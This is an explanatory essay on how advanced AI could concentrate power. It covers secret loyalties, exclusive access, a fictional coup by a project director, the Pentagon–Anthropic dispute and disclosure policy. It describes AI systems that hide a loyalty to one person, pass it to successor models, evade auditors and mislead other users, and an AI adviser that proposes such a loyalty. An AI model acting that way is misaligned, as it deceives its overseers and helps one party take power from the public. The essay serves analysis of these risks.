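A *secret loyalty* is a hidden disposition, deliberately built into an AI model, to serve one party. Forethought considers the head of a leading AI company the most likely culprit, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign spy could also do it.

In 2025 it would have been very hard to build a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. Researchers had already trained models to hide their aims, but the deception was crude and took a lot of technical work that colleagues would have seen. That obstacle disappears once AI can do AI research. An executive could then tell an obedient AI workforce to build the loyalty into the next model, which would build it into its successor. An army might later buy a system descended from those models and test it carefully, but years after the tampering took place. Detection methods will improve too, but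 Forethought worries that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they audit, or too little access to the model and its training data.

### The best AI for a few

Neither kind of loyalty is enough for a coup until governments and armies rely on AI. *Exclusive access*, where a few executives or officials keep for themselves AI that is far better than everyone else's, could be dangerous even before then. They could use it to hack, design weapons or plan a political campaign.

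Access to advanced AI was fairly broad in 2025. Employees of AI companies could use versions with few safety restrictions, and the public got restricted versions some months later. Forethought expects access to narrow, partly for legitimate reasons. A company that builds an AI with superhuman hacking ability has good reason not to release it, and perhaps to keep it from most of its staff. The chief executive can still insist on using it unmonitored. Researchers who need access for their work will lose it if AI takes over their jobs.

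In one scenario, a company automates its own research and then most of its other work, earns trillions of dollars and builds factories run by robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the factories make an army of tiny drones to neutralise political and military leaders. Raising a private army has always taken many workers and a long time, so somebody would notice, but a fully automated company could do it without telling any employees.

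This danger depends heavily on one project getting far ahead, and no developer has yet stayed ahead for long. Forethought accepts that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had comparable AI, but argues that rising costs, faster AI research or a government decision to merge the leading projects could put one project far ahead.

### How a research director could become head of state

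Forethought's most detailed scenario combines all three dangers. In it, the United States puts frontier AI development and the compute it needs under a single authority, Project Prometheus, in 2030, and gives the fictional Dr Nathan Reeves broad powers to run it. Once the project has an AI that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him.

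As the project approaches superintelligence, Reeves begins to fear that the Pentagon will misuse it. He consults an AI adviser that nobody else has access to, and it suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. His AI workforce does so, and each generation passes the loyalty on to the next. Outside organisations test the systems but miss the loyalty, because no one else has AI good enough to detect it. The armed forces then widely adopt drones, tanks and communication networks that Prometheus designed. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House. The generals can't countermand the order, and Reeves declares himself head of state.

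Each advantage helped him get the next. The openly obedient AI researchers could insert the secret loyalty because no human colleague was left to object, and exclusive access to the best AI kept outsiders from finding it. Secret loyalty can also strengthen exclusive access, since secretly loyal systems could give their master their full abilities while performing badly for everyone else or giving them misleading advice.

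The story also shows where people could have stopped Reeves. The researchers would have seen their colleagues being replaced one team at a time, and any of them could have gone to Congress, although each replacement might have looked like ordinary cost-cutting. If the army had bought its drones from several independent developers, Reeves would not have controlled all of them. He would also have had to govern a large country after taking power. Forethought argues that AI workers could make strikes and civil disobedience useless, but this would require AI that can already run much of the economy. The scenario shows how such a takeover could happen but does not estimate how likely it is.

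### Losing power without a coup

Leaders can also gather power slowly, and often legally. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Coups have become rarer, and concern has grown about *backsliding*, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his power. Many governments lack the staff to use their legal powers in full. With cheap AI labour, a president could have every opponent's tax returns and building permits examined for mistakes, and leave his friends alone. He could also use AI to replace staff in bodies meant to restrain him, such as an electoral commission.

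Surveillance makes opposition harder to organise. In PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, the leading example is Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities combine biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to monitor the Uyghur population. Democracies use some related tools. *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) reports on a preprint by Sania, Ziosi and Barez that examines six systems for surveillance, predictive policing or manipulating information, including the number-plate cameras of the American company Flock Safety. One feature they look for is the "symbolic safeguard", an oversight procedure that nobody really enforces.

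People also have to understand what is happening before they can resist it. 80,000 Hours calls the erosion of that ability *epistemic interference* and describes it as the least studied of its routes to concentrated power. In its fictional scenario, citizens ask their AI advisers about a merger of two giant AI companies, and the advisers, which those same companies built, argue persuasively that the merger serves the national interest. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of AI's persuasive effect wore off within months, which is a reason to doubt that one campaign could do lasting damage. But an adviser that people consult every day can renew the effect each time.

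Citizens could also lose much of their economic bargaining power. Governments have a selfish reason to keep people healthy and educated because they depend on their taxes, and workers can go on strike. 80,000 Hours argues that this reason would vanish if AI companies provided most of the revenue, and that strikes would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' work. Elections might continue, but events could move too fast for a vote every few years to matter much. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", the tendency of governments that live on oil or minerals to answer less to their citizens. The comparison offers some hope, since Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and remained one afterward.

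A weak state would not safeguard liberty. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) starts from the idea that liberty survives in a narrow corridor between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. AGI could push a society out of that corridor by increasing state surveillance and control, or by making private actors so capable that the state lost its legitimacy. In the second case, unelected people might end up making the decisions.

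### Engineers, henchmen and officials

Autocrats who replace their officials with AI still need people to build and maintain it. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers the new digital praetorians, after the guards who protected Roman emperors and eventually auctioned off the throne. A ruler can't check their work, and they decide which warnings reach him. During an uprising they could delay data by a few hours or let a recognition system fail, and he might never learn they did it deliberately. The Kremlin seems to know how much it needs such people. When IT specialists began leaving Russia in 2022, it offered them deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages.

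Forethought's argument suggests that AI able to do AI research could replace the engineers too, so whether the objection holds depends on how far automation has gone. Until AI can maintain and improve itself, a ruler depends on a few powerful engineers instead of many unreliable servants. He can pay the engineers well and watch them closely, but he can't easily replace them. After that he no longer needs them, but he has to trust machines that he understands even less. Somebody else may have given the machines a secret loyalty, or they may have aims that nobody intended. In the second case, Forethought notes, a coup might succeed and the AI might then take power from the coup's leader. 80,000 Hours adds that fear of this could deter some people from attempting a coup.

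Rulers also need people to act on what their cameras show. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that a regime's henchmen can still shirk, defect or disobey, however good its surveillance. This is a strong objection to claims about existing systems, but a weaker one to Forethought's scenarios, which assume robots that can do the henchmen's work.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes how a government that uses AI to predict dissent must choose between missing plotters and flagging innocent people. Suppose that 100 people in a city of a million are plotting against the government, and that a system detects 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The police then have a list of 90 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people, whose friends and families may turn against the regime if it arrests them all. If the police raise the threshold for an alarm,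 they make fewer enemies but miss more plotters. According to the article, China has swung between tightening and abruptly loosening control for this reason. However, a ruthless government may accept thousands of wrongful arrests, and cheap AI investigators could narrow down the list. The facial recognition in Beraja and colleagues' study seems to have reduced unrest even though it was presumably far from perfect.

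Institutions may also resist, as the Chinese counties did when they switched off Zero Trust. Armies are cautious about new weapons, and 80,000 Hours notes that most powerful people stand to lose if a small group takes over, which gives them a strong reason to prevent it. But they have to notice the threat in time, which is one reason Forethought wants companies to disclose what their models can do and how they use their compute. They also have to act before a war or other emergency gives the leader an excuse to rush. A determined leader might remove the safeguards, although Forethought thinks many would-be usurpers are opportunists who would never try without an easy opportunity.

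More government control over AI companies would make it harder for an executive to seize power, but 80,000 Hours warns that it could make it easier for a government official to do so. A state that merged the leading companies to restrain their executives would create the job that Reeves held. Forethought therefore advises governments to avoid a single central AI project unless they need one to reduce other dangers.

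## How control over access becomes leverage

A government that leaves AI development to private companies can still control it by deciding who may sell AI, and to whom. The companies have a similar power over the customers who use their closed models. Governments and companies both began using these powers openly in 2026, most visibly when the United States government tried to cut off Anthropic for refusing to allow some military uses of its model.

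### Watching and cutting off

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how economic networks give some states power over others. In many networks, a few hubs carry most of the traffic because newcomers want to connect where most others already are. A government with legal authority over a hub can collect information from whatever passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the *panopticon effect*, after a prison design that lets one guard see into every cell. The government can also shut an opponent out of the network, which they call the *chokepoint effect*.

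SWIFT is a Belgian messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. Monitoring and exclusion conflict, because a government can't use the network to watch an opponent it has cut off. An opponent that expects to be cut off also has a reason to build another way to make payments.

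Governments can effectively control access to computing power by restricting sales of AI chips, but this does little to help them monitor how the chips are used. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the rules several times. Chips already sold keep working, so a ban mostly limits what the buyer can get next. The maker also can't see what the chips it has sold are computing.

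A cloud provider knows how much computing a customer uses and for how long, which may be enough to notice a large training run. It can also close the customer's account at once. This gives cloud companies power even over OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their hardware.

The owner of a closed model has the most precise control, because every request goes through servers that it runs or rents. It can refuse one customer, or one kind of question from any customer. Anthropic noticed what the hackers in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign were doing with Claude and banned their accounts. Someone who runs a model's weights on their own hardware avoids both the monitoring and the bans. The American military's version of Claude comes close to that arrangement, and two courts later weighed this fact very differently.

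### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what went wrong. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI could choose and fire on a target without a human decision.

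In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Under Secretary Emil Michael by email that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. If an agency may legally buy the location records of millions of phones, human analysts could follow only a few of the owners, but an AI might follow all of them, and "all lawful uses" would cover that.

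In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's contracts for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a *supply-chain risk*, a label Congress created for suppliers who might compromise government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats conflicted, because the first treated Claude as too dangerous to use and the second treated it as essential.

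Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that relied on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

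Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic used the Pentagon's purchasing as leverage over other companies. Many large companies sell to the military, and few of them could afford to give up that business to keep working with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would even have covered the cloud companies that rent chips to Anthropic, because the largest of them are military contractors. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for the ban.

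The public learned of all this in pieces. Hegseth published his January policy, Amodei wrote and gave interviews about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and unnamed sources told reporters how the talks were going. Michael gave the department's official reasons in a four-page memorandum on 2 March, three days after Hegseth's announcement, but Anthropic saw the memorandum only after it had sued. The lawsuit also revealed an email that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal.

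### Two courts and two statutes

The department had designated Anthropic under two similar laws, which different courts review, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
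| Court | Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful |

Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures in March. In August she ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She relied heavily on the government's own words. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nobody at the department had recorded a supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public, and Michael was still trying to close a deal after he had called the company an unacceptable threat.

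She also found that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition, because she read § 3252 as covering covert sabotage and Anthropic had openly insisted on a contract term. The department had also skipped required steps. Hegseth never explained to Congress which milder measures he had considered. The department's intelligence under secretary should have written the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

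Although the government lost on other points, Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's directive violated the separation of powers, and she left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic by ordinary means.

The appeals court for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under § 4713. Because that law covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, the majority did not require a hostile motive. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, on the majority's reasoning, Anthropic manipulates Claude in the ordinary sense of the word when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The majority also rejected the constitutional claims.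 It held that the department had promptly given Anthropic its reasons and a chance to respond, and had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its views on AI policy.

The difference in wording explains why the two courts could disagree about the statutes, but not why they disagreed about the government's motives or about what Anthropic could do to a military system. Katsas pointed out that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over a military operation abroad had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin had considered similar events and found them minor. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention met refusals because it used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In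 the other, an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation, and Amodei then confirmed to the department that the company had no objection.

The military's copy of Claude doesn't change after delivery. Anthropic can't read the department's prompts, alter the model or switch it off, and by the time of Judge Lin's ruling the government had backed away from its claim that the company could interfere with a deployed model. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the D.C. Circuit found that Anthropic's role in training the model and its ability to supply updates were enough to uphold the supply chain risk designation. Judge Katsas reasoned that a company able to enforce its contract terms through training might leave the military with a defence system that would "fail to engage" (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s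 Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

That is a version of the worry about secret loyalties, and it can't be dismissed in general. At a hearing in July, government lawyers argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the department to evaluate as it would a piece of hardware. But the argument applies to every company that sells the military a closed model. Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was technically no riskier than other "black box" models, which left only the department's distrust of Anthropic to set it apart. If tests can't reveal a hidden disposition, replacing one black box with another does little to solve the problem. Giving auditors better access to every supplier's models and training records would help more.

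The narrower exclusion still bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, though Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business with contractors and with civilian agencies. MeriTalk cites Michael as saying that the Pentagon had moved about two-thirds of its Anthropic-based infrastructure to competitors by June. Anthropic might therefore gain little military business even if it eventually wins.

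Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided two days later, when Morse predicted that it would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

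### A company's veto and a government's punishment

Unlike the president, who commands the armed forces, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was not elected. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* describes the company's position as "reverse regulation", in which private firms tell public institutions how they may use a critical technology. The article acknowledges that such contract terms are legal and common, but raises concerns about companies using their leverage to settle basic questions of privacy and national security.

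A company's limits on use also raise a practical military concern, because a commander under missile attack can't wait for the company to answer the phone. Michael said in a sworn declaration that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of their limits. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argued that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but that keeping control over lawful military uses creates too much uncertainty. Anthropic answered that it had never objected to particular operations and would help the department move to another supplier if the two sides couldn't agree.

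Anthropic's power to veto the Pentagon's uses of AI depended on whether the Pentagon could buy from other suppliers. It could, and Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns. Anthropic's refusal therefore caused the department some delay and extra work, but did not stop it from using AI. If only one company had a model good enough for the job, its terms would bind the government almost as tightly as a law, even though no legislature had passed them. Because other suppliers exist, Anthropic's refusal can also do only so much to protect citizens. Its terms may prevent the use of Claude for mass surveillance, but it would take legislation to prevent the use of all other models.

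The case against the government rests mainly on the scale of its response. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy from another company if it disliked Anthropic's terms, but Hegseth also tried to stop thousands of other companies from dealing with Anthropic. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting from the D.C. Circuit's ruling, wrote that she did not believe Congress had meant to make contractors choose between obeying the defence secretary and being labelled a national security threat. Companies could lose their freedom to refuse the defence secretary's demands, including demands that most voters would also refuse.

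The courts have given such companies only partial protection. Lin left open whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves protected speech, according to *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (Guariglia, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that supported Anthropic in court. Her ruling protected Anthropic largely because it had criticised the government in public, so a company that refused quietly might have a weaker claim. Lyskawa (2026) reported in *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* that the D.C. Circuit's decision might make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. If Anthropic had kept quiet, Americans would have known much less about what their military wanted to be free to do with AI.

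### Glasswing and selective access

While Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, it had to decide who should get Mythos, its new model and its most capable at hacking. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, a programme that gave access to selected organisations instead of the general public, so that they could look for weaknesses in important software and repair them.

The security case for giving defenders access to Mythos first is fairly strong. The model completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack. If Anthropic had released it to everyone at once, attackers would have started as early as defenders and had an easier job. An attacker needs only one exploitable weakness, while a defender has to find the weaknesses, write fixes and get them installed on every machine, which can take years.

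Selective access also lets Anthropic decide who deserves protection. Suppose it gives the model to a large bank but not to a small one. The large bank can repair its software and advertise its safety, while the small one remains exposed to any attacker who obtains similar AI. The small bank can't check whether Anthropic had a good reason to leave it out. If the head start lasts for months, the chosen organisations may also learn to use the model for purposes that have little to do with security. Selective access depends on the same power to decide who may use the best AI as the exclusive access that Forethought describes as a route to a coup, but it is far milder because many organisations with different interests share the model.

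A head start is easier to justify if it ends. Once the chosen organisations have fixed the flaws they were given the model to find, continuing to restrict access does less for security and more for their advantage over everyone else. But new software brings new flaws, so a company can always find a security reason to extend the restriction. If the company published its rules for choosing participants and set a date for reviewing the restriction, outsiders could judge whether the reason still holds.

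The federal government was among those who benefited. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before offering it outside the company, and later gave government partners access. According to news reports Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying it around mid-April, and the White House budget office was preparing to let other agencies do the same. On 17 April, less than two months after Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed possible collaboration.

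That spring the White House also asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos. Officials could make the same security argument Anthropic had made for Glasswing, that each new user is another chance for the model to leak or be misused. But the government was itself a user of Mythos, so limiting access for others preserved its own advantage. The request had no legal force and Anthropic could in theory decline it, but the company had just seen what the government might do to a company that refused.

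### Surprise controls and "presidential regulation"

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department went beyond requests and used export controls, which normally keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers, to make Anthropic suspend its newest models. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (15 June 2026) called the controls a surprise and the most significant intervention American officials had ever made in an AI company's operations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had warned Wall Street about the dangers of models such as Mythos, was one of the main officials in the negotiations that followed. The article warned that the controls could set a precedent for OpenAI, Google and Meta.

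Outsiders had trouble telling whether this was a safety measure or a continuation of the Pentagon's quarrel. A commenter on *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reported that the Trump adviser David Sacks had denied any connection with the quarrel and hoped that Anthropic would "easily resolve" the matter. The commenter took this to mean that Anthropic first had to put an end to *jailbreaks*, the tricks that get a model past its safety restrictions, and doubted that this would be easy. One commenter's second-hand account is weak evidence of what officials wanted. But the commenter also raised a sensible worry that other companies might start hiding what their models can do if strong test results bring government intervention.

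The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman criticise this informal way of governing, which they call "presidential regulation". An American agency that wants a new rule usually publishes a draft, takes public comments and explains its final decision, and a court can then check the explanation against the evidence. When officials instead act through requests, threats and negotiations with one company, competitors don't know what the rules are, and others with an interest in the outcome get no chance to object. The president can also treat friends and critics differently without explaining why.

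The best argument for the informal method is that it is fast. Drafting a rule can take years, and a model that can break into banks may appear before the rule is finished. Some secrecy may also be necessary, since a detailed public explanation could show attackers what the model can do. These are good reasons to let officials act first in an emergency, but weaker reasons for never publishing an explanation or for leaving a temporary restriction in place without review.

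In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic could at least challenge formal decisions that Congress had required the department to justify in writing. The lawsuit made the memorandum, the emails and the sworn declarations public. A company that gives in to a private request has nothing to challenge in court, and usually has good commercial reasons not to talk about it.

### When the company cuts off its customers

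Anthropic also used its control over access against its own users when it released Claude Fable 5, restricting developers who wanted to use the model to build competing language models. According to *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, an essay by a former Google Brain employee published by the online education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic at first secretly weakened the model's answers for users it detected doing language-model research, then reversed the practice after a backlash. Anthropic had argued that it was unsafe to let others make such advances. The essay finds this unconvincing from a company that built its business on openly published research, including Google's paper on the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

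The secrecy made this worse than an ordinary refusal. A researcher whom Anthropic turns away can go to another company, but one who receives deliberately poor answers may blame their own research and abandon a good idea. It also combined both Farrell and Newman's effects, because Anthropic could identify potential rivals by watching how they used the model and then hold them back without their knowledge.

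OpenAI was more open about its plan to cut off a customer, Cursor, which makes a popular program for writing code with AI and relied partly on OpenAI's models. SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, bought Cursor in 2026. SpaceX also owns the developer of Grok, which competes with OpenAI's models, and Musk had already sued OpenAI. On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date.

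OpenAI had an understandable commercial motive, since few companies want to supply a rival with their best product. A rival that owned Cursor might also learn much from seeing how OpenAI's models handled programmers' work. But many programmers who used Cursor stood to lose a tool because of a deal they had no part in. They had about eleven weeks' notice and could switch to other models, or to another program that still offered OpenAI's. The notice would have been of little use if only one company had models good enough for their work.

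## How disclosure is meant to restrain abuse

OpenAI's notice to Cursor's users was useful because they had alternatives. American factory workers have gained less from a similar warning. A 1988 law requires employers to give 60 days' notice before closing a large plant. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) reviewed the research on this law and rated it ineffective. Workers who got a warning were somewhat more likely to find a job right after the closure, but those who didn't tended to stay unemployed longer than workers who got no warning. There are few documented cases of an employer calling off a closure because a union or a town heard about it in time.

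The employers disclosed the right fact, and the workers understood it but by then could do little about it. Anyone who wants to restrain an AI company or a government through disclosure therefore has to say who will use the information and what those people have the power to do.

### From a published fact to changed behaviour

A government makes an organisation publish a fact. People take the fact into account and change what they do, for example by buying from somebody else. The organisation notices and improves to win its customers back. Fung and colleagues call this process an *action cycle*, and three of them later built their book *Full Disclosure* around it.

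The book is about products and public services, but the same steps could restrain the abuse of AI. If a company had to disclose an unreleased model with exceptional hacking skills, a legislator's adviser could read and understand the disclosure, and the legislator could call a hearing or hold up a government contract. The chief executive, expecting this, might decide not to let anyone use the model unsupervised.

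Disclosure can fail at the first step if the disclosed fact is false or incomplete. Enron and WorldCom published their earnings every quarter, as the law required, while hiding large expenses. American states that required hospitals to report medical errors had trouble detecting unreported ones, because few people are in the room when an error happens and even the patient may not know about it. An executive who misuses his company's AI would be even harder to catch, because the only trace might be a log on the company's servers.

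People may also ignore or misunderstand what they read. Workers who handle dangerous chemicals understood only about 60% of the information in the safety sheets their employers had to provide. Journalists misread figures on toxic pollution by treating the pounds a factory released as a measure of danger, although a pound of one chemical can be far more harmful than a pound of another. AI test results are at least as easy to misread. A legislator who hears that a model completed 22 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack can't be expected to know whether that is alarming.

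Experts can help by interpreting disclosures for others. Few small investors read company accounts closely, but analysts do, and their advice moves share prices. Information also works better when it reaches people as they are making a decision. Hospital report cards mostly did not, because patients often arrive in an emergency or go where their doctor or insurer sends them.

Even well-informed people may be unable to act on what they know. Employees who learn that their workplace is hazardous can't easily quit or change how the place is run. Citizens who learn that their police force has bought a new surveillance system have similarly few options until the next election.

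Finally, the organisation may respond in the wrong way. One study in New York and Pennsylvania found that report cards for heart surgery were associated with more operations on healthier patients, which is an easy way for surgeons to improve their numbers. Fung and colleagues therefore distinguish a policy that has *effects*, meaning that it changes what people do, from one that is *effective*, meaning that those changes serve its purpose. If a shopper reads the label and picks biscuits low in calories but high in saturated fat, labelling has had an effect without benefiting the shopper's heart.

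Organisations that have to disclose what they do often change before anyone has reacted to the disclosure. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public saw the first figures. This anticipation matters more for abuses of power than for consumer products, because customers can stop buying a bad product after they have tried it, but after a successful coup there may be nobody left who can punish its leader.

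### Why exposure may not deter

A simple inequality shows how much depends on the power to act. Someone who is considering an abuse expects to gain *G* from it. Let *p* be the chance that others detect it, *q* the chance that someone able to act then does so, and *L* what the abuser loses in that case. The abuse stops being worthwhile when

p × q × L > G

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an abuser of power stands to gain 10 and would lose 100 if someone detected the abuse and acted on it. If the chance of detection is 50% and the chance that anyone then acts is 10%, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5, which is less than the gain. A strict disclosure law that raises the chance of detection to 90% raises the expected loss only to 9, and even certain detection would raise it only to 10, equal to the gain. But if the chance of detection stays at 50% and the chance that someone acts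 rises to 30%, the expected loss is 15, which is enough to deter a calculating abuser.

Disclosure would be more effective with different numbers. If a strong regulator would act on abuse 30% of the time but has only a 10% chance of discovering it, the abuser's expected loss is 3, and raising the chance of discovery to 50% would be enough to deter. Disclosure therefore helps most when someone with the power to act doesn't know about the abuse, and least when everyone already knows.

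Disclosure can also make action more likely by reaching more people who can act. If three officials each have an independent 10% chance of acting, the chance that at least one does is about 27%. With a 50% chance of detection, that is enough to deter the abuser in this example. But if the president can dismiss all three, their decisions are not independent, and the chance that at least one acts may be little higher than with a single official.

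The possible loss also depends on when the plotter is exposed. He may go to prison if he is exposed early but lose nothing if he already controls the courts, so late disclosure can be worthless for deterrence. The inequality also assumes that abusers calculate. An overconfident leader may underestimate all the risks, and one who already expects prison if he loses office may accept very bad odds.

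The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows that exposing a government's action is different from having the power to stop it. Hegseth publicly announced his ban on dealing with Anthropic, and the publicity did not make him withdraw it. Anthropic needed a judge who could declare the government's measures unlawful.

### What AI developers would have to reveal

Forethought's scenarios of AI-enabled coups depend heavily on secrecy, and the organization wants developers to disclose five kinds of information. Each kind would expose some abuses but not others.

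| What the developer discloses | Abuse it could expose | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, including those of unreleased models | Leaders keeping a far better AI for themselves | What they use it for |
| Uses, users and computing power | Hacking, weapons design or political work for an insider | Work disguised as something ordinary |
| Model specifications | AI that must obey one person above the law | A secret loyalty that nobody wrote down |
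| Safeguards against coups | Executives who can bypass monitoring | Whether the safeguards work |
| Risk assessments | A developer that knows of a danger and does nothing | Dangers that nobody looked for |

Disclosure matters most for capabilities in AI research, military research, hacking, strategy and persuasion. Forethought wants it to cover models deployed internally, because a company may use them to build their successors long before the public sees either. If officials learned that a company had a model exceptionally good at hacking, the government could fix weaknesses in its networks before anyone used the model to attack them.

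A model's capabilities alone don't reveal abuse, since a company may have good reasons to build a model that can hack. Overseers also need to know who uses it, for what, and with how much computing power. Computing power is a useful clue because a large project needs a lot of it, however the project is described. If a fifth of a company's chips were being used for something no board member had heard of, the board would have reason to ask about it. Individual requests reveal less, because an employee who looks for flaws in software may be planning to repair them or to exploit them. Forethought notes that some misuse becomes visible only across many sessions, so it wants developers to keep logs and review them for patterns.

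A model specification could reveal loyalty to a single leader. If the specification for a military robot put the president's orders above a court's, generals and legislators could object before the army bought any. Forethought thinks users should always be able to see a model's specification, so that they don't rely on an AI that works against their interests. For military systems and AI research, it thinks several parties should get the full text and the public should get a redacted version. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* adds that publishing such details would let outsiders look for weaknesses in them.

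A published specification can help testers detect a secret loyalty, even though nobody would write the loyalty into it, because it gives them a standard to test the model against. Random departures from the specification probably come from a fault, but a model that departs from it whenever the chief executive's interests are at stake may have a secret loyalty. This is one reason to publish how well models follow their specifications, as Forethought also recommends. Finding a loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances would take a deeper audit.

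Ideally, a developer would publish everything to reduce the risk of a coup, but Forethought accepts that publishing some information would endanger national security, help criminals or give away trade secrets. That information should instead go to many of the developer's employees, officials in the executive, legislators from all the major parties, and expert bodies such as government AI institutes and independent auditors. Where possible, academics, allied countries, civil society groups and journalists should get it too. Auditors would need enough access to check that the information is accurate and that the developer has not redacted it merely to avoid embarrassment.

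Including all the major parties in disclosure is a sensible precaution. If a president misuses AI, officials he appointed have reasons to keep quiet, and legislators from his party may too. An opposition legislator has a political reason to speak up. She might also exaggerate, so it helps to have auditors who know the facts.

In addition to disclosure, Forethought proposes independent boards with real authority, contracts that let companies and governments veto each other's most dangerous projects, and perhaps a requirement that developers get a regulator's approval for some of those projects. These measures raise the chance that someone acts on the information, which a disclosure rule alone may barely change.

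### Whistleblowers, human and artificial

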